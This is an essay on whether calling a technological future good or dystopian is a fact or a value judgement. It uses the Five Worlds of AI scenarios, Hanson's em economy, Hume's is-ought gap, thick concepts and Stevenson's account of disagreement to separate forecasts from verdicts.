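# Is It a Fact or a Value Judgement That a Future Would Be Good or Dystopian? Metaethics and the Forecasting of Transformative Technology

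## What is being judged when a future is called good or dystopian

People who study where technology is heading predict what will happen, such as which jobs machines will do, who will own the machines, and how closely governments will be able to watch people. They also judge the future they predict, calling it progress, a utopia or a dystopia. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what kind of claim such a judgement is, and in particular whether it states a fact, as a prediction does, or expresses something more like a preference. The question matters in practice because two people can agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether the future they expect is worth having.

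The question of what is being judged comes up incidentally in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), where the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sort the possible futures of artificial intelligence into five scenarios. They borrowed the format from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five possible worlds for complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mathematical conjectures that exclude one another, so exactly one of them is ours. Aaronson and Barak warn that their own scenarios are looser, since they chose extreme cases, assigned them no probabilities, and allow for mixtures.

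| World | What happens | Amount of change | How good |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Progress runs out of steam, perhaps because costs climb too fast. AI raises productivity a little and disappoints, much as nuclear power did. | None | Neutral |
| Futurama | AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one but remains a tool. Poverty falls, and more people get food, healthcare and education. | Moderate | Moderately good |
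| AI-Dystopia | The revolution is just as large. Surveillance spreads, jobs disappear, a tiny elite gets rich, and people lose the power to refuse orders. | Moderate | Moderately bad |
| Singularia | AIs improve themselves without human help and treat people as benevolent gods would, with unlimited abundance. | Large | Very good |
| Paperclipalypse | AIs improve themselves in the same way, but are hostile or indifferent to humans, who go extinct. | Large | Very bad |

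The last two columns come from a reader, Malcolm S, who plotted the worlds on two axes in the comments under Aaronson and Barak's essay. He noticed that none of the worlds sits at "large change, neither good nor bad on balance". He thought that kind of future, a radical mixture whose overall merit is a matter of opinion, was more likely than either extreme.

Most of the borders between the worlds are factual. They depend on whether AI fizzles, whether it stays a tool or becomes something like a new species, and, for Singularia and Paperclipalypse, whether any humans are left. The border between Futurama and AI-Dystopia is unusual because their technical assumptions are similar, and Aaronson and Barak grant that the same future could be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others. They compare this to the present, where some people look at modern civilisation and see billions lifted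 out of poverty, while others see the remaining (and in places rising) inequality and call it a capitalist dystopia.

Futurama and AI-Dystopia differ in their social facts as well as in the judgement, but the two lists of facts don't exclude each other. A future can have less poverty and better medicine along with more surveillance and a richer elite. If only the facts listed for Futurama come true, or only those for AI-Dystopia, most people will agree on whether to call the future good or dystopian. Disagreement starts when both lists come true together, and the comparison with the present suggests that this is a real possibility.

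Nor do sharp factual borders guarantee agreement about value. Isaac Grosof, another commenter, objected that the fate of humans was not what separated a good singularity from a bad one for him. He cared whether *some* kind of beings would live interesting and joyous lives, human or otherwise. When the physicist John Preskill asked where the world was in which everyone becomes a cyborg, Aaronson replied that it probably belonged inside Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither. He also called AI-Dystopia the most politically loaded of the five worlds, and thought that people could load it in opposite directions. His suspicion was that such scenarios usually carry the implicit claim that society is *already* a dystopia, because the wrong people hold power, and that AI would merely strengthen them. If he is right, some quarrels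 about the future of AI are quarrels about the present. (None of this has kept forecasters away: Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) invites them to put probabilities on the five names.)

### Four distinctions

In an imagined 2070, machines do nine-tenths of the work that people now do for pay, and every adult receives an income that covers housing, food and medical care. Cameras cover every public street, software identifies everyone who passes, and street crime has almost disappeared. A few hundred families own most of the machines.

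That paragraph is a *description* of a future. It states what would happen, in words that people with opposed values could accept. A *verdict* is the judgement that the future described would be good, bad, utopian or dystopian. "People are free at last from drudgery and fear" and "a watched and useless population lives on handouts" both look like reports, but they are close to verdicts.

Some things are good only as means, and others are good in themselves. Hardly anyone wants cameras for their own sake. A defender wants them because they prevent crime, and an opponent might answer that crime fell because the population grew older. That dispute is factual, and a criminologist could help with it. But if the opponent concedes that the cameras work and still objects because she thinks it bad in itself for people to live under constant observation, crime statistics can't answer her objection.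 Similarly, someone who valued his job for the wage has lost nothing by 2070, but someone who thinks that doing needed work is part of a good life has lost a great deal. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, drew roughly this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* presents him as holding that reason informs people about the means to their ends, but that the knowledge that A causes B never concerns someone who is indifferent to both.

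A future can also be good for someone without being good overall. The society of 2070 is presumably good for the families who own the machines. To judge whether it is good overall, we also need a view about whose good counts and how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and the description includes neither. One commenter on the Five Worlds essay imagined a dystopia that is good for nobody, in which companies own one another in a loop, with no human shareholder at the top, and accumulate assets indefinitely. In Grosof's view, by contrast, a future without humans could be very good for the beings who live in it. What is good for someone is not a purely factual matter either. Whether a secure income without a job is good for the person who receives it depends on what makes a life go well, and people disagree about that.

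Finally, whether the society of 2070 is good is a question in ethics, while metaethics is about what someone is doing when she calls it good. She might be stating a fact that holds whatever anyone thinks, expressing an attitude, or trying to state a fact where there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares two facts about a diamond: it is made of carbon whatever people believe, but it is worth, say, $1000 only because of what people think it is worth. A metaethicist wants to know whether the badness of a dystopia resembles the carbon, the price, or neither. Even if it resembles the price, it would be hasty to conclude that there is nothing to know, because a person can know a price or get it wrong.

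Answers in ethics and metaethics vary independently. Two people may both condemn the society of 2070, though one thinks she is reporting a fact and the other thinks he is expressing an attitude. Two others may agree about what kind of claim a moral judgement is but reach opposite judgements about that society.

### What Hume's point leaves open

Hume also made the best-known remark on how descriptions relate to verdicts. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he complained that writers on morals begin by reasoning in the ordinary way about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then suddenly use "ought" in every sentence. They never explain how the "ought" sentences follow from the earlier ones. The usual slogan is that no "ought" follows from an "is".

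In *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), Charles Pigden explains Hume's remark about "is" and "ought" as a point of logic. The premise that software identifies everyone who walks down a street in 2070 does not logically entail that nobody ought to bring such a society about. Adding the premise "nobody ought to bring about a society that identifies every passer-by" makes the argument valid, but that premise contains an "ought", and somebody has to defend it. When an argument moves straight from a forecast to a verdict, a critic can therefore use Hume's remark to ask for the missing premise about value.

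The reason has little to do with morality in particular. In a valid argument the conclusion can't contain substantial matter that the premises lack. From premises that never mention rents, nobody can deduce that rents will rise, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about rents. (The logician Arthur Prior found a technical exception. From "cameras watch every street" it does follow that either cameras watch every street or the city ought to be abolished. But the "ought" is idle there, since any other phrase in its place would leave the inference just as good. Pigden therefore restricts the principle to conclusions in which the "ought" does some work.)

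The point is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it concerns only logic, and some inferences hold because of what their words mean. One of Pigden's examples is "Fritz is a bachelor, therefore Fritz has no wife". This inference is safe because of the meaning of "bachelor", not because of its form, which it shares with "Obama is a Democrat, therefore Obama has no trousers". If "good" meant something like "conducive to human flourishing", a sufficiently full description of 2070 would likewise imply whether that future was good. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore held that no such definition of "good" is possible. On Pigden's reading, Hume did not hold this view. He defined a virtue as a quality that wins a spectator's approval, and thought it a matter of fact which qualities do.

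Many philosophers have taken the gap between "is" and "ought" as evidence that value judgements are neither true nor false, and are closer to cheers or commands. Pigden grants that if they were cheers, nobody could deduce them from facts. But this shows only that the theory implies the gap, and its supporters need to show that the gap supports the theory. They could argue that the theory best explains the gap, but there is a simpler explanation, which is that the conclusion of a valid argument on any subject contains nothing that wasn't already in the premises. We should therefore expect the gap whether or not there are facts about value.

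Pigden's reading of Hume is one of several, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few passages in Hume have caused more controversy. Some interpreters think the passage excludes values from the realm of facts. Others think Hume meant only that people need feelings of approval and disapproval to get the ideas of virtue and vice, after which they can infer particular moral conclusions from factual premises, as he often did himself. The logical point stands whoever is right about Hume. Francis Snare makes a more troubling observation, that on the standard reading Hume must simply assume that no purely factual statement is itself evaluative. That assumption looks safe for "cameras watch every street" but much less safe for "the government oppresses its citizens".

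### Why transformative technology makes the question harder

The society of 2070 differs from today's by more than a few new products. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The EA Forum (2020) has a general version of the definition that does not mention AI. Transformative technology, in this sense, is technology that changes society about as much as farming or industry did. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. They tend to underestimate how high a bar it sets, and he suggests that this may be partly because of widespread talk of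 a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means a much smaller change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

The definition concerns how large a change is, not whether it is good. Karnofsky counts advanced surveillance and autonomous weapons among the technologies that could qualify. Even so, measuring the size of a change involves some choice about what matters. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) plot economic output and the capacity to make war over four thousand years to show how large the industrial revolution was, and they present both as measures of human *progress*. A pacifist could accept the data on war-making capacity but would surely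 reject calling its growth progress.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find that all transformative change is practically irreversible, in the sense that no group could undo it even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. For example, abolishing electricity now would probably kill a catastrophic number of people. They also use the related idea of "lock-in", a path that a society can hardly leave once it has taken it, without implying that the path is good or bad. A judgement made after such a change may be accurate but too late to be useful.

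Judging a future is even harder because the people who live in it may not judge it as people do now. Karnofsky's list of other potentially transformative developments includes the ability to modify the human body and brain, a social science good enough to change how people think and live, and dramatic shifts in cultural values. Jeroen Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, starts from the view that technology and values shape each other, and finds it hard to anticipate where this leads because the range of possible values is vast. The Futurama scenario includes a mild version of such a change, in which humanity gets used to machines that outperform its experts.

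Suppose that by 2070 hardly anyone minds surveillance cameras, and people who grew up under them find the old wish for anonymity a little odd, perhaps even suspicious. Forecasters can estimate how likely this is, but their forecast would not settle whether such acceptance makes the cameras all right. One observer will say that a society is good if its members, knowing the facts, are content with it. Another will say that their contentment is the worst thing about it, since the cameras produced it. It seems parochial to judge 2070 by present values, but the values of 2070 seem compromised as a standard because the cameras helped to form them. The problem barely arises with a new medicine or road, because patients and drivers want much the same things before and after its introduction.

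Someone assessing a future like this can take the difficulties in a sensible order. The first step is to separate the forecast from the verdict, because until then nobody can tell what the parties disagree about. The next is to trace each disagreement to its source, since evidence is needed to settle whether cameras prevent crime but may not settle how much privacy is worth. The disagreements that remain raise the metaethical question of what kind of claim a verdict is. If some of the values involved turn out to be like preferences, the assessor still has to decide how much weight they deserve and check the verdicts for error, because even a preference can rest on a mistake. After that it makes sense to ask forecasters whether the outcome will be good, under a written rule for settling the answer. The decision comes last, and the people responsible may well have to make it while their verdicts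 still differ.

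## Separating the forecast from the verdict

Writing about the future usually mixes prediction with judgement, often in a single word. An assessor can take the two apart in four steps:

1. List the words that praise or condemn.
2. Replace each one with what people in that future would observe.
3. Ask whether someone with opposed values could accept the result.
4. State the verdict separately, together with the standard behind it.

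In the complaint that in 2070 "a watched and useless population lives on handouts", the loaded words are "useless" and "handouts". "Watched" can stay, since a defender of the cameras would agree that they watch people. "Useless" might become "most adults can do no job that a machine would not do more cheaply", and "handouts" might become "an income that every adult receives, whether or not she works". An admirer of this society could accept both descriptions. The verdict then gets its own sentence, "This future is bad because a good life includes being needed." The admirer can attack that standard without disputing the employment figures.

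The third step exists because people rarely notice the value judgements they share with everyone around them. "Progress", for example, sounds neutral to people who all want the change in question. It helps to show the rewritten forecast to someone who actually holds the opposing view, since imagined opponents tend to raise too few objections.

### A society of copied minds

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is a good test because Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, set out to describe a future in detail without recommending it. An em, short for "emulation", is a working computer model of a person's brain, which engineers make by scanning the brain in fine detail. The em thinks, works and falls in love much as the original person would, but it can run faster or slower than a human brain, and its owner can copy it like any other file.

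In *Book Review*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander explains how copying transforms the labour market. A company with a thousand jobs for programmers finds one brilliant, tireless programmer and copies her a thousand times. Because the supply of such workers is unlimited, wages fall to subsistence level, which for an em means the rent on its hardware. The economy might double every month or faster, and ordinary humans with savings become very rich. The era lasts a year or two by the calendar, though the ems experience it as millennia.

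Hanson expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10 per cent once he allows for the chance that they don't. His assumption that ems are hard to modify matters a good deal for what follows. He told Andy Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that people can copy ems, erase them and change their speed, but can only tweak their minds in small ways.

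The left-hand column below contains wording from Alexander's review, and the right-hand column gives a neutral replacement.

| Evaluative wording | What people would observe |
|---|---|
| Ems earn "starvation wages" | An em's pay barely covers the rent on its hardware. It never goes hungry, since it has no body to feed. |
| Ems work "very long hours" | Most ems work for half or more of their waking hours. |
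| Ems are "happy" | Most ems say that they are content. Their employers copied them from people who like hard work. |
| Erasing a spare copy is "murder" | A copy does a task, and then someone deletes it. Other copies with the same earlier memories carry on, and ems mostly take this calmly. |

The rewriting reveals a discrepancy. Hanson writes in his book that ems work "half or more of their waking hours," but Alexander at one point describes them working eighteen hours a day. Both are very long hours, and a reader could easily miss the difference, although some people would tolerate the first and not the second.

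Someone who loathes this society and someone who would like to live in it could both accept the right-hand column, so the verdicts can be stated separately. Hanson does not consider the em world a dystopia, and he advises readers to look at it first through its residents' eyes. They have no dirt or cockroaches, little petty crime and plenty of work, and they are not unhappy. His standard seems to be that a society is acceptable if its members are comfortable and content with it. Alexander answers that the society in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* also has low crime, ample food and full employment, and that dystopian fiction exists to remind us that people value more than material security. He grants that the em world is hard to fault on utilitarian grounds if everyone in it is happy. He calls his own values provincial and arbitrary, but he means to defend them anyway.

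A third standard may be more common than either. In *Choices*, the book's chapter on whether the em era would be good, Hanson writes that the answer depends on the criteria. He reports a 2013 study by Bain and colleagues in which people evaluated possible futures for 2050. They cared mostly about benevolence, meaning how honest, warm and caring future people would be, and little about wealth, pleasure, freedom, crime or disease. By that standard, wages and hours hardly matter, and the assessor needs to know how ems treat one another.

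### Where the argument returns to facts

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He claims expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next great social change, but less on how likely this is or how valuable the resulting civilisation would be. He thinks Alexander accepts nearly everything within the book's main focus and disagrees only on those two side topics.

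Alexander and Hanson disagree partly about what ems would be like. Alexander accepts most of Hanson's conditional forecast, though he argues separately that artificial intelligence will probably arrive before ems do. But he expects employers to give em workers the equivalent of stimulants, applied to selected parts of the brain, and to take control of the switch to each worker's reward centre. These workers would never have, or want, a thought about anything except the task in hand. He sees almost no interesting difference between this and an economy of automated companies trading with one another after humans have disappeared. His harshest criticism is therefore of a future that Hanson does not predict.

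Much of Hanson's reply is therefore about facts. He argues that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive. Breaks help workers get more done, both by keeping them motivated and by letting their minds wander, which helps them notice hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to the immediate task also lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex help them do. These habits evolved because they were useful, so he expects employers to repair and reuse them rather than throw them out.

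An occupational psychologist could test several of these claims, at least on humans. But a calculation in Hanson's own book weakens the claim about breaks. Mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent per minute of work and recovers by about 1 per cent per minute of rest, so a human worker should rest for roughly a tenth of the day. Hanson infers that many em tasks will take about an hour, and that many short-lived copies will last about that long. A copy that exists for an hour needs no break, however, because its employer can delete it when it tires and start another from the same rested original. Breaks may therefore be essential to output even if most copies never take one. A commenter on Overcoming Bias added that a slightly more efficient em could take over a whole industry through its copies, which would make research into tweaks very profitable.

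The facts about breaks and wandering minds could change Hanson's verdict more easily than Alexander's. If Hanson is right on all of these points, the em world contains thoughtful, sociable workers who like their jobs, but Alexander had already rejected that world before he mentioned stimulants. If Alexander is right, Hanson may have to reconsider, since he defends ems partly by arguing that they remain recognisably human.

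Hanson makes one argument about value. He observes that most of the people we admire are workaholics, and he includes Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job in psychiatry. Hanson can't believe that people who admire such lives would find nothing of value in ems who live similarly. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks only leisure has value, but it has less force against someone who admires a workaholic partly because the workaholic could have chosen otherwise.

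### Can every evaluative word be replaced?

The second step assumes that an assessor can find a neutral replacement for any evaluative word. Some philosophers deny this for thick terms, which describe and evaluate at once. Bernard Williams, who introduced the label in 1985, observed that whether such a word applies depends on how the world is, and that when it does apply, it tends to give people reasons to act. An act is selfish, for example, only if the person who does it puts herself before others to some degree, whereas almost anything can be bad. Like Williams, Hilary Putnam thought that description and evaluation are fused in these words, and he argued against the sharp division between facts and values that the four steps seem to rely on.

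John McDowell gave the best-known argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* reconstructs in two premises. Applied to "dystopian", the first premise is that if the word could be split into a negative attitude and a neutral description that fits exactly the societies people call dystopian, an outsider could learn the description and apply the word correctly to new cases without any idea of what people object to in those societies. The second is that no outsider could do this. McDowell thinks both are true and concludes that the split is impossible.

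His premise about the outsider is plausible. Someone who learned the word from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* might define it by surveillance, fear and a single ruling party. That definition would leave out *Brave New World*, whose citizens are mostly comfortable and content. If he widened it to any community that shapes its members' wishes and gives each of them a fixed place, it would include many monasteries. To pick out the right societies, he seems to need some grasp of what people object to in them.

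Simon Blackburn holds that there are no thick concepts, only loaded words, which speakers habitually use to convey an attitude that is not part of the words' meaning. Pekka Väyrynen also locates the evaluation in how people use the words, though he still calls them thick. Words whose values a speaker rejects support this view. A person can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display and still refuse to condemn it. If "lewd" followed from that description, and "bad in a way" followed from "lewd", she would condemn the dance just by accepting the description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* adds that, according to many writers, a thick term can change from negative to positive with the context. For example, a film critic who calls a city "gorgeously dystopian" can be praising its rain, neon and cameras.

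However, "dystopian" differs from "lewd" when it is applied to a real future. Someone who admires the em world will deny that it is a dystopia, and hardly anyone would call it both dystopian and very good. The condemnation seems to be part of the word's meaning, so the account in terms of loaded words fits "dystopian" rather badly.

One can accept all this and still separate the word's evaluation from its description. Stephan Burton proposed that "selfish" means something like "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". By analogy, "dystopian" would mean "bad because of some particular way in which a society works". No single neutral description then covers every dystopia, which explains why McDowell's outsider cannot predict where the word applies.

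That is enough for an assessor, because she is considering one future, not every possible society, and can ask the person who condemns it which features he has in mind. Alexander's list would include the lack of leisure, the loss of ordinary parenthood and the drugs. McDowell's point still matters for drawing up the list, because someone with no feeling for an objection will not know what to put on it. Hanson could accept most of Alexander's list as a description of *some* future, but he probably would not have thought to start with those items.

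### Empirical claims with a value standard inside

A forecast such as "this policy raises well-being" can also look like ordinary social science and still depend on a value judgement. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls such statements mixed claims, meaning empirical hypotheses about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement. (A prudential judgement concerns what is good for the person herself.) One of her examples is that long commutes are correlated with lower well-being. Researchers can test this, but only after someone decides what well-being is. Psychologists work with three conceptions: a favourable balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, satisfaction with one's life as a whole, and flourishing, which includes competence, good relationships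 and a sense of meaning.

The choice of how to define well-being can reverse a finding. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. If they are right, "economic growth raises well-being" may be true when well-being means how people evaluate their lives and false when it means how they feel, even if everyone agrees about the data.

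In 1961 the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel proposed a remedy that resembles the second step. He distinguished appraising, where a scientist endorses an ideal and judges whether something meets it, from estimating, where she only measures how far it has the features the ideal requires. He wanted scientists to estimate, so a researcher following him would claim only that *if* well-being is a favourable balance of emotions, then life as an em raises it. People with different ideals can accept that conditional.

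Alexandrova thinks that this only moves the value judgement to a worse place, because someone still has to choose what follows the "if". The public can't make that choice, because its members disagree. Researchers can't test every conception either, since the world's traditions include well-being as knowledge of God and as a meditative state, and drawing up a shortlist means judging which conceptions are plausible. Leaving the choice to philosophers also fails, in her view, because questions of value arise even in the details of a study. It also ignores what researchers learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists, for example, regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being *because* they know how institutions harmed orphans.

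Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be value free?* criticises a familiar attitude among scientists, that working out what true well-being is "is not my job". Hanson said nearly the same to Fitch, that it was not his job to make readers like or dislike the em world, only to tell them what was likely to happen. Her criticism applies to only part of his work. An economist can forecast wages, working hours and numbers of copies without a standard of value, because the definitions of these quantities don't contain one. But the step from "ems say they are content" to "ems are doing well" presupposes such a standard, and Hanson's favourable verdict depends on that step.

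For claims that have to stay mixed, Alexandrova gives three rules. Researchers should state the values their measures presuppose. They should check whether the claim holds on all the conceptions that people in the dispute accept. If it does, it doesn't matter which conception is right. If it doesn't, experts, officials and the people affected should deliberate together about the choice. She cites the British Office for National Statistics, which held a national consultation between 2010 and 2012 and produced a measure that combines reported happiness and life satisfaction with items such as life expectancy.

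The em world probably fails the second rule. If Hanson's forecast is right, ems do well on emotions and life satisfaction, but whether they flourish depends on how much relationships and children matter compared with competence and achievement. The third rule is then hard to follow, because the people affected do not exist yet and employers will decide which of them are created.

Her criticism of Nagel matters less to an assessor than to a science of well-being, because a statistical office must publish some measure, whereas an assessor can stop for a while at a set of conditionals. The assessor can report that the em world does well by two standards and is doubtful by a third, and leave the choice among those standards for the fourth step, where everyone can see that it is a choice.

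### Ord's definition of existential catastrophe

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Humans could go extinct, civilisation could collapse beyond recovery, or civilisation could survive in an unrecoverable dystopia, stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value".

Ord sorts these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, and the EA Forum has an example of each. An *undesired* dystopia is one that nobody wants. Alexander once imagined a society in which everyone must take strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate it, but none of them can safely stop. An *enforced* dystopia is one that some people want, as the rulers in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* do. A *desired* dystopia is one that most inhabitants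 want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an advanced civilisation that has handed over its work to digital minds, which may insist that their lives are worth living even though none of them turns out to be conscious.

Many of the terms in this scheme can be replaced with neutral descriptions. "Extinction" means that no humans are left. "Unrecoverable" means that nobody ever gets out. That is a matter of fact, though people at the time could hardly be sure of it. Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that someone who watches a totalitarian regime take over the world can't know whether it will last. "Desired" means that most inhabitants would choose to keep their society if they were free to say so. (For Bostrom's digital minds, it can only mean that they behave as if they would.) People who despise a society and people who love it could agree on whether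 these descriptions fit it.

"Potential" has no such replacement. Humanity could still do many things under a permanent dictatorship, so the potential it would lose must be potential for something worth having. Greaves suggests that losing potential, on the best understanding of the term, amounts to losing expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Forecasters can supply the probabilities but not the values.

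Even "humanity" gets its meaning partly from ethics. The post *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord as saying he uses the word because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If new kinds of moral agent come into existence, he wants "humanity" to include them.

One could try to avoid these value judgements by defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone. Greaves's best version of this definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". It is much closer to a description, but it leaves out permanent totalitarian rule and a collapse to subsistence farming, which worry the same analysts. It also no longer guarantees that the event is bad. Whether early extinction is a great loss depends on whether the absence of future happy people counts as a loss, how much suffering weighs against happiness, and what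 humans do to other animals.

Different standards also classify different futures as dystopias. Most people would call it a triumph if everyone, for ever, lived as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. According to the EA Forum, a classical utilitarian might have to call that future a dystopia, because a world designed for the greatest possible happiness would contain vastly more value and would now be out of reach. Conversely, Bostrom's unconscious civilisation is a catastrophe on many moral theories but perhaps not on one that puts preventing suffering first, because nobody in it suffers.

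Whether the Age of Em would be one of Ord's desired dystopias is partly a matter of fact. Hanson forecasts that most ems would want to keep their society, which a survey of ems could confirm. He also expects the era to end within about two years, so it would be recoverable and fall outside Ord's definition, unless whatever came next preserved its faults. But a dystopia must also contain little value, and Hanson and Alexander could agree on every survey answer and still disagree about whether the em world does.

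## Finding out whether a disagreement is about facts or values

Once two people have separated their forecasts from their verdicts, they can look for the source of any remaining disagreement. The usual starting point is a distinction that the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson drew in his 1937 article *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms*.

### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

Two people disagree in belief when one believes something and the other disbelieves it. They disagree in attitude when one favours something, the other is against it, and neither is content to leave the other's preference as it is. In 1937 Stevenson still called this "disagreement in interest". In his example, one person wants to spend the evening at the cinema and the other at the symphony. Neither has said anything false, yet they disagree in an ordinary sense.

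They can still argue sensibly. One points out that Greta Garbo is on at the Bijou, and the other that Toscanini is conducting an all-Beethoven programme. If the second person admires Garbo and hadn't heard about the film, the news may change what she wants. Stevenson argues more generally that many disagreements in attitude rest on disagreements in belief, because people would often stop disagreeing if they knew exactly what they were choosing and what would follow from it. Evidence can settle a disagreement in attitude only to the extent that it rests on a disagreement in belief.

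Stevenson's second example is a disagreement that evidence may not settle. A sympathetic man and a cold one argue about whether a public dole would be good. They might discover every consequence of the dole and still disagree, only because their temperaments differ. The same could happen if one were poor and unemployed and the other rich. Stevenson thinks no rational method could then resolve the disagreement, although the sympathetic man may still describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that his opponent comes to share his concern. Stevenson calls this persuasion and sees no reason to scorn it.

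Stevenson developed the distinction in his book *Ethics and Language* (1944) and in an essay of 1948. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes the essay's example of a wage dispute between a union and a company. The union wants higher wages and the company opposes them, but they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and how much the company could pay and still make a profit. Stevenson thought that nearly all moral disputes mixed disagreements about facts and attitudes in this way. He still gave attitudes the main role, because they determine when a dispute is over and, according to Oxford University Press's summary of the essay, which facts matter to it. The wage dispute ends if the two sides agree on a wage, even if they still differ about the cost of living, but it continues if they agree on every figure and still want different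 wages.

People easily confuse disagreement in attitude with disagreement *about* attitudes, which is a kind of disagreement in belief. Two forecasters who both detest street cameras may still dispute whether most people in 2070 will approve of the cameras in their streets. A survey in 2070 would show which forecaster was right.

Agreement can also mislead. Two people may both welcome the society of 2070, one because she expects the few hundred families to lose control of the machines and the other because he expects them to keep it. They agree in attitude only because they disagree in belief, and they will stop agreeing once they learn whether the families kept control.

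Stevenson's definition requires at least one party to want to change the other's mind. An assessor needs to drop this condition because she will often be comparing people who have never met. The philosopher Michael Ridge describes a version without it, in which two people disagree if their attitudes cannot both be satisfied.

### Stipulating the facts

Stevenson's claim suggests a test. Each side lists every fact it thinks bears on the verdict. Both sides then suppose that the first side is right about all the listed facts, and each gives its verdict. They repeat this supposing that the second side is right. If they agree both times, the dispute rested on beliefs and they should look for evidence. If they disagree both times, at least part of the dispute is a disagreement in attitude.

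Suppose a defender of the cameras in 2070 believes that officials never misuse the recordings, and an opponent believes that officials use them for blackmail. If he believed what she does about the officials, he might well condemn the cameras too. If she believed what he does, she might drop her objection, in which case their disagreement is about facts and an audit could settle it. But she might still object to constant observation in itself, even if the officials are honest.

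That last result, in which they agree given her facts but disagree given his, is probably common. Their difference in values matters only if he is right about the officials, so they should investigate the officials before they argue about privacy.

The test covers only the facts on the list. The opponent may agree to suppose that officials never misuse the recordings, but still picture the officials she knows. Her objection will then look like a difference in values when it rests on a belief that nobody wrote down. One remedy is to ask her what would have to change before she accepted the cameras. If she says that people would need a way to switch them off, the list was missing a fact. If she can't think of anything, that is some evidence of a disagreement in attitude, though there may be a change she would accept but hasn't imagined.

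Facts about minds are harder to stipulate than facts about crime. Two people can both suppose that a certain machine is conscious and mean different things by it, because they disagree about what would make it true. Many people also think that a machine could behave exactly as a conscious being does and feel nothing. If they are right, observing its behaviour could not show whether it is conscious. Whether the machine is conscious may then be a factual question that evidence never answers, so we can't assume that every factual question can be resolved.

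Values can also shape beliefs. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Stevenson mentions people who wishfully believe they will win the lottery, and drinkers who want one more beer and so form convenient beliefs about when the pub closes. The union and the company may estimate the company's profits similarly. Where this happens, settling one fact achieves little, because the side that loses the point will find another. Someone who gives up one factual claim after another without changing his verdict may be doing this. Stipulation helps a little, since a person can grant a fact for the sake of argument without admitting defeat.

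A dispute that continues after everyone agrees on the descriptive facts doesn't prove that there are no facts about value. *An Alternative to Relativism* sets out a view called divergentism, which holds that moral claims are true or false, and not merely relative to someone's standards, but that two people may still disagree about them when neither lacks relevant information or is thinking badly. A divergentist could say that the defender of the cameras is wrong about privacy, while Stevenson would say that the defender and his opponent have different attitudes. The test only identifies what the parties still disagree about once they agree on the descriptive facts.

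### Caplan and Hanson on human extinction

On Econlib in June 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan asked his colleague Robin Hanson to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): Earth as it now exists, the em era as Hanson describes it, and the em era if it ends in human extinction within one calendar year.

Hanson repeated that he was an expert on facts, not values, but he answered the questions. Because of the third question, he thought Caplan was asking about the total value of the entire future, so he interpreted the first two that way too.

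| Future, as Hanson understood it | Hanson's rating |
|---|---|
| No ems or other AI ever appear, and humans continue until they die out naturally | 2 |
| Humanity reaches the em era and so has a decent chance of continuing further | 5 |
| Humanity reaches the em era, and biological humans go extinct a year later | 4.9 |

Caplan replied on Econlib the next day that this extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even an infinite population of ems would not mitigate it. (He added that he was not even slightly worried about robots wiping out mankind.)

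Part of this disagreement is about the scale. On Hanson's numbers, losing every biological human cancels one-thirtieth of what humanity gains by reaching the em era. Caplan concluded that Hanson treats extinction as a minor downside of progress. Hanson answered that a drop from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge, as he believes. Both descriptions fit the same 0.1 drop, because Caplan compares the harm with everything else at stake and Hanson compares it with harms of an ordinary size. Caplan may also have wanted to know only how good life would be during the em era, which is not the question Hanson answered.

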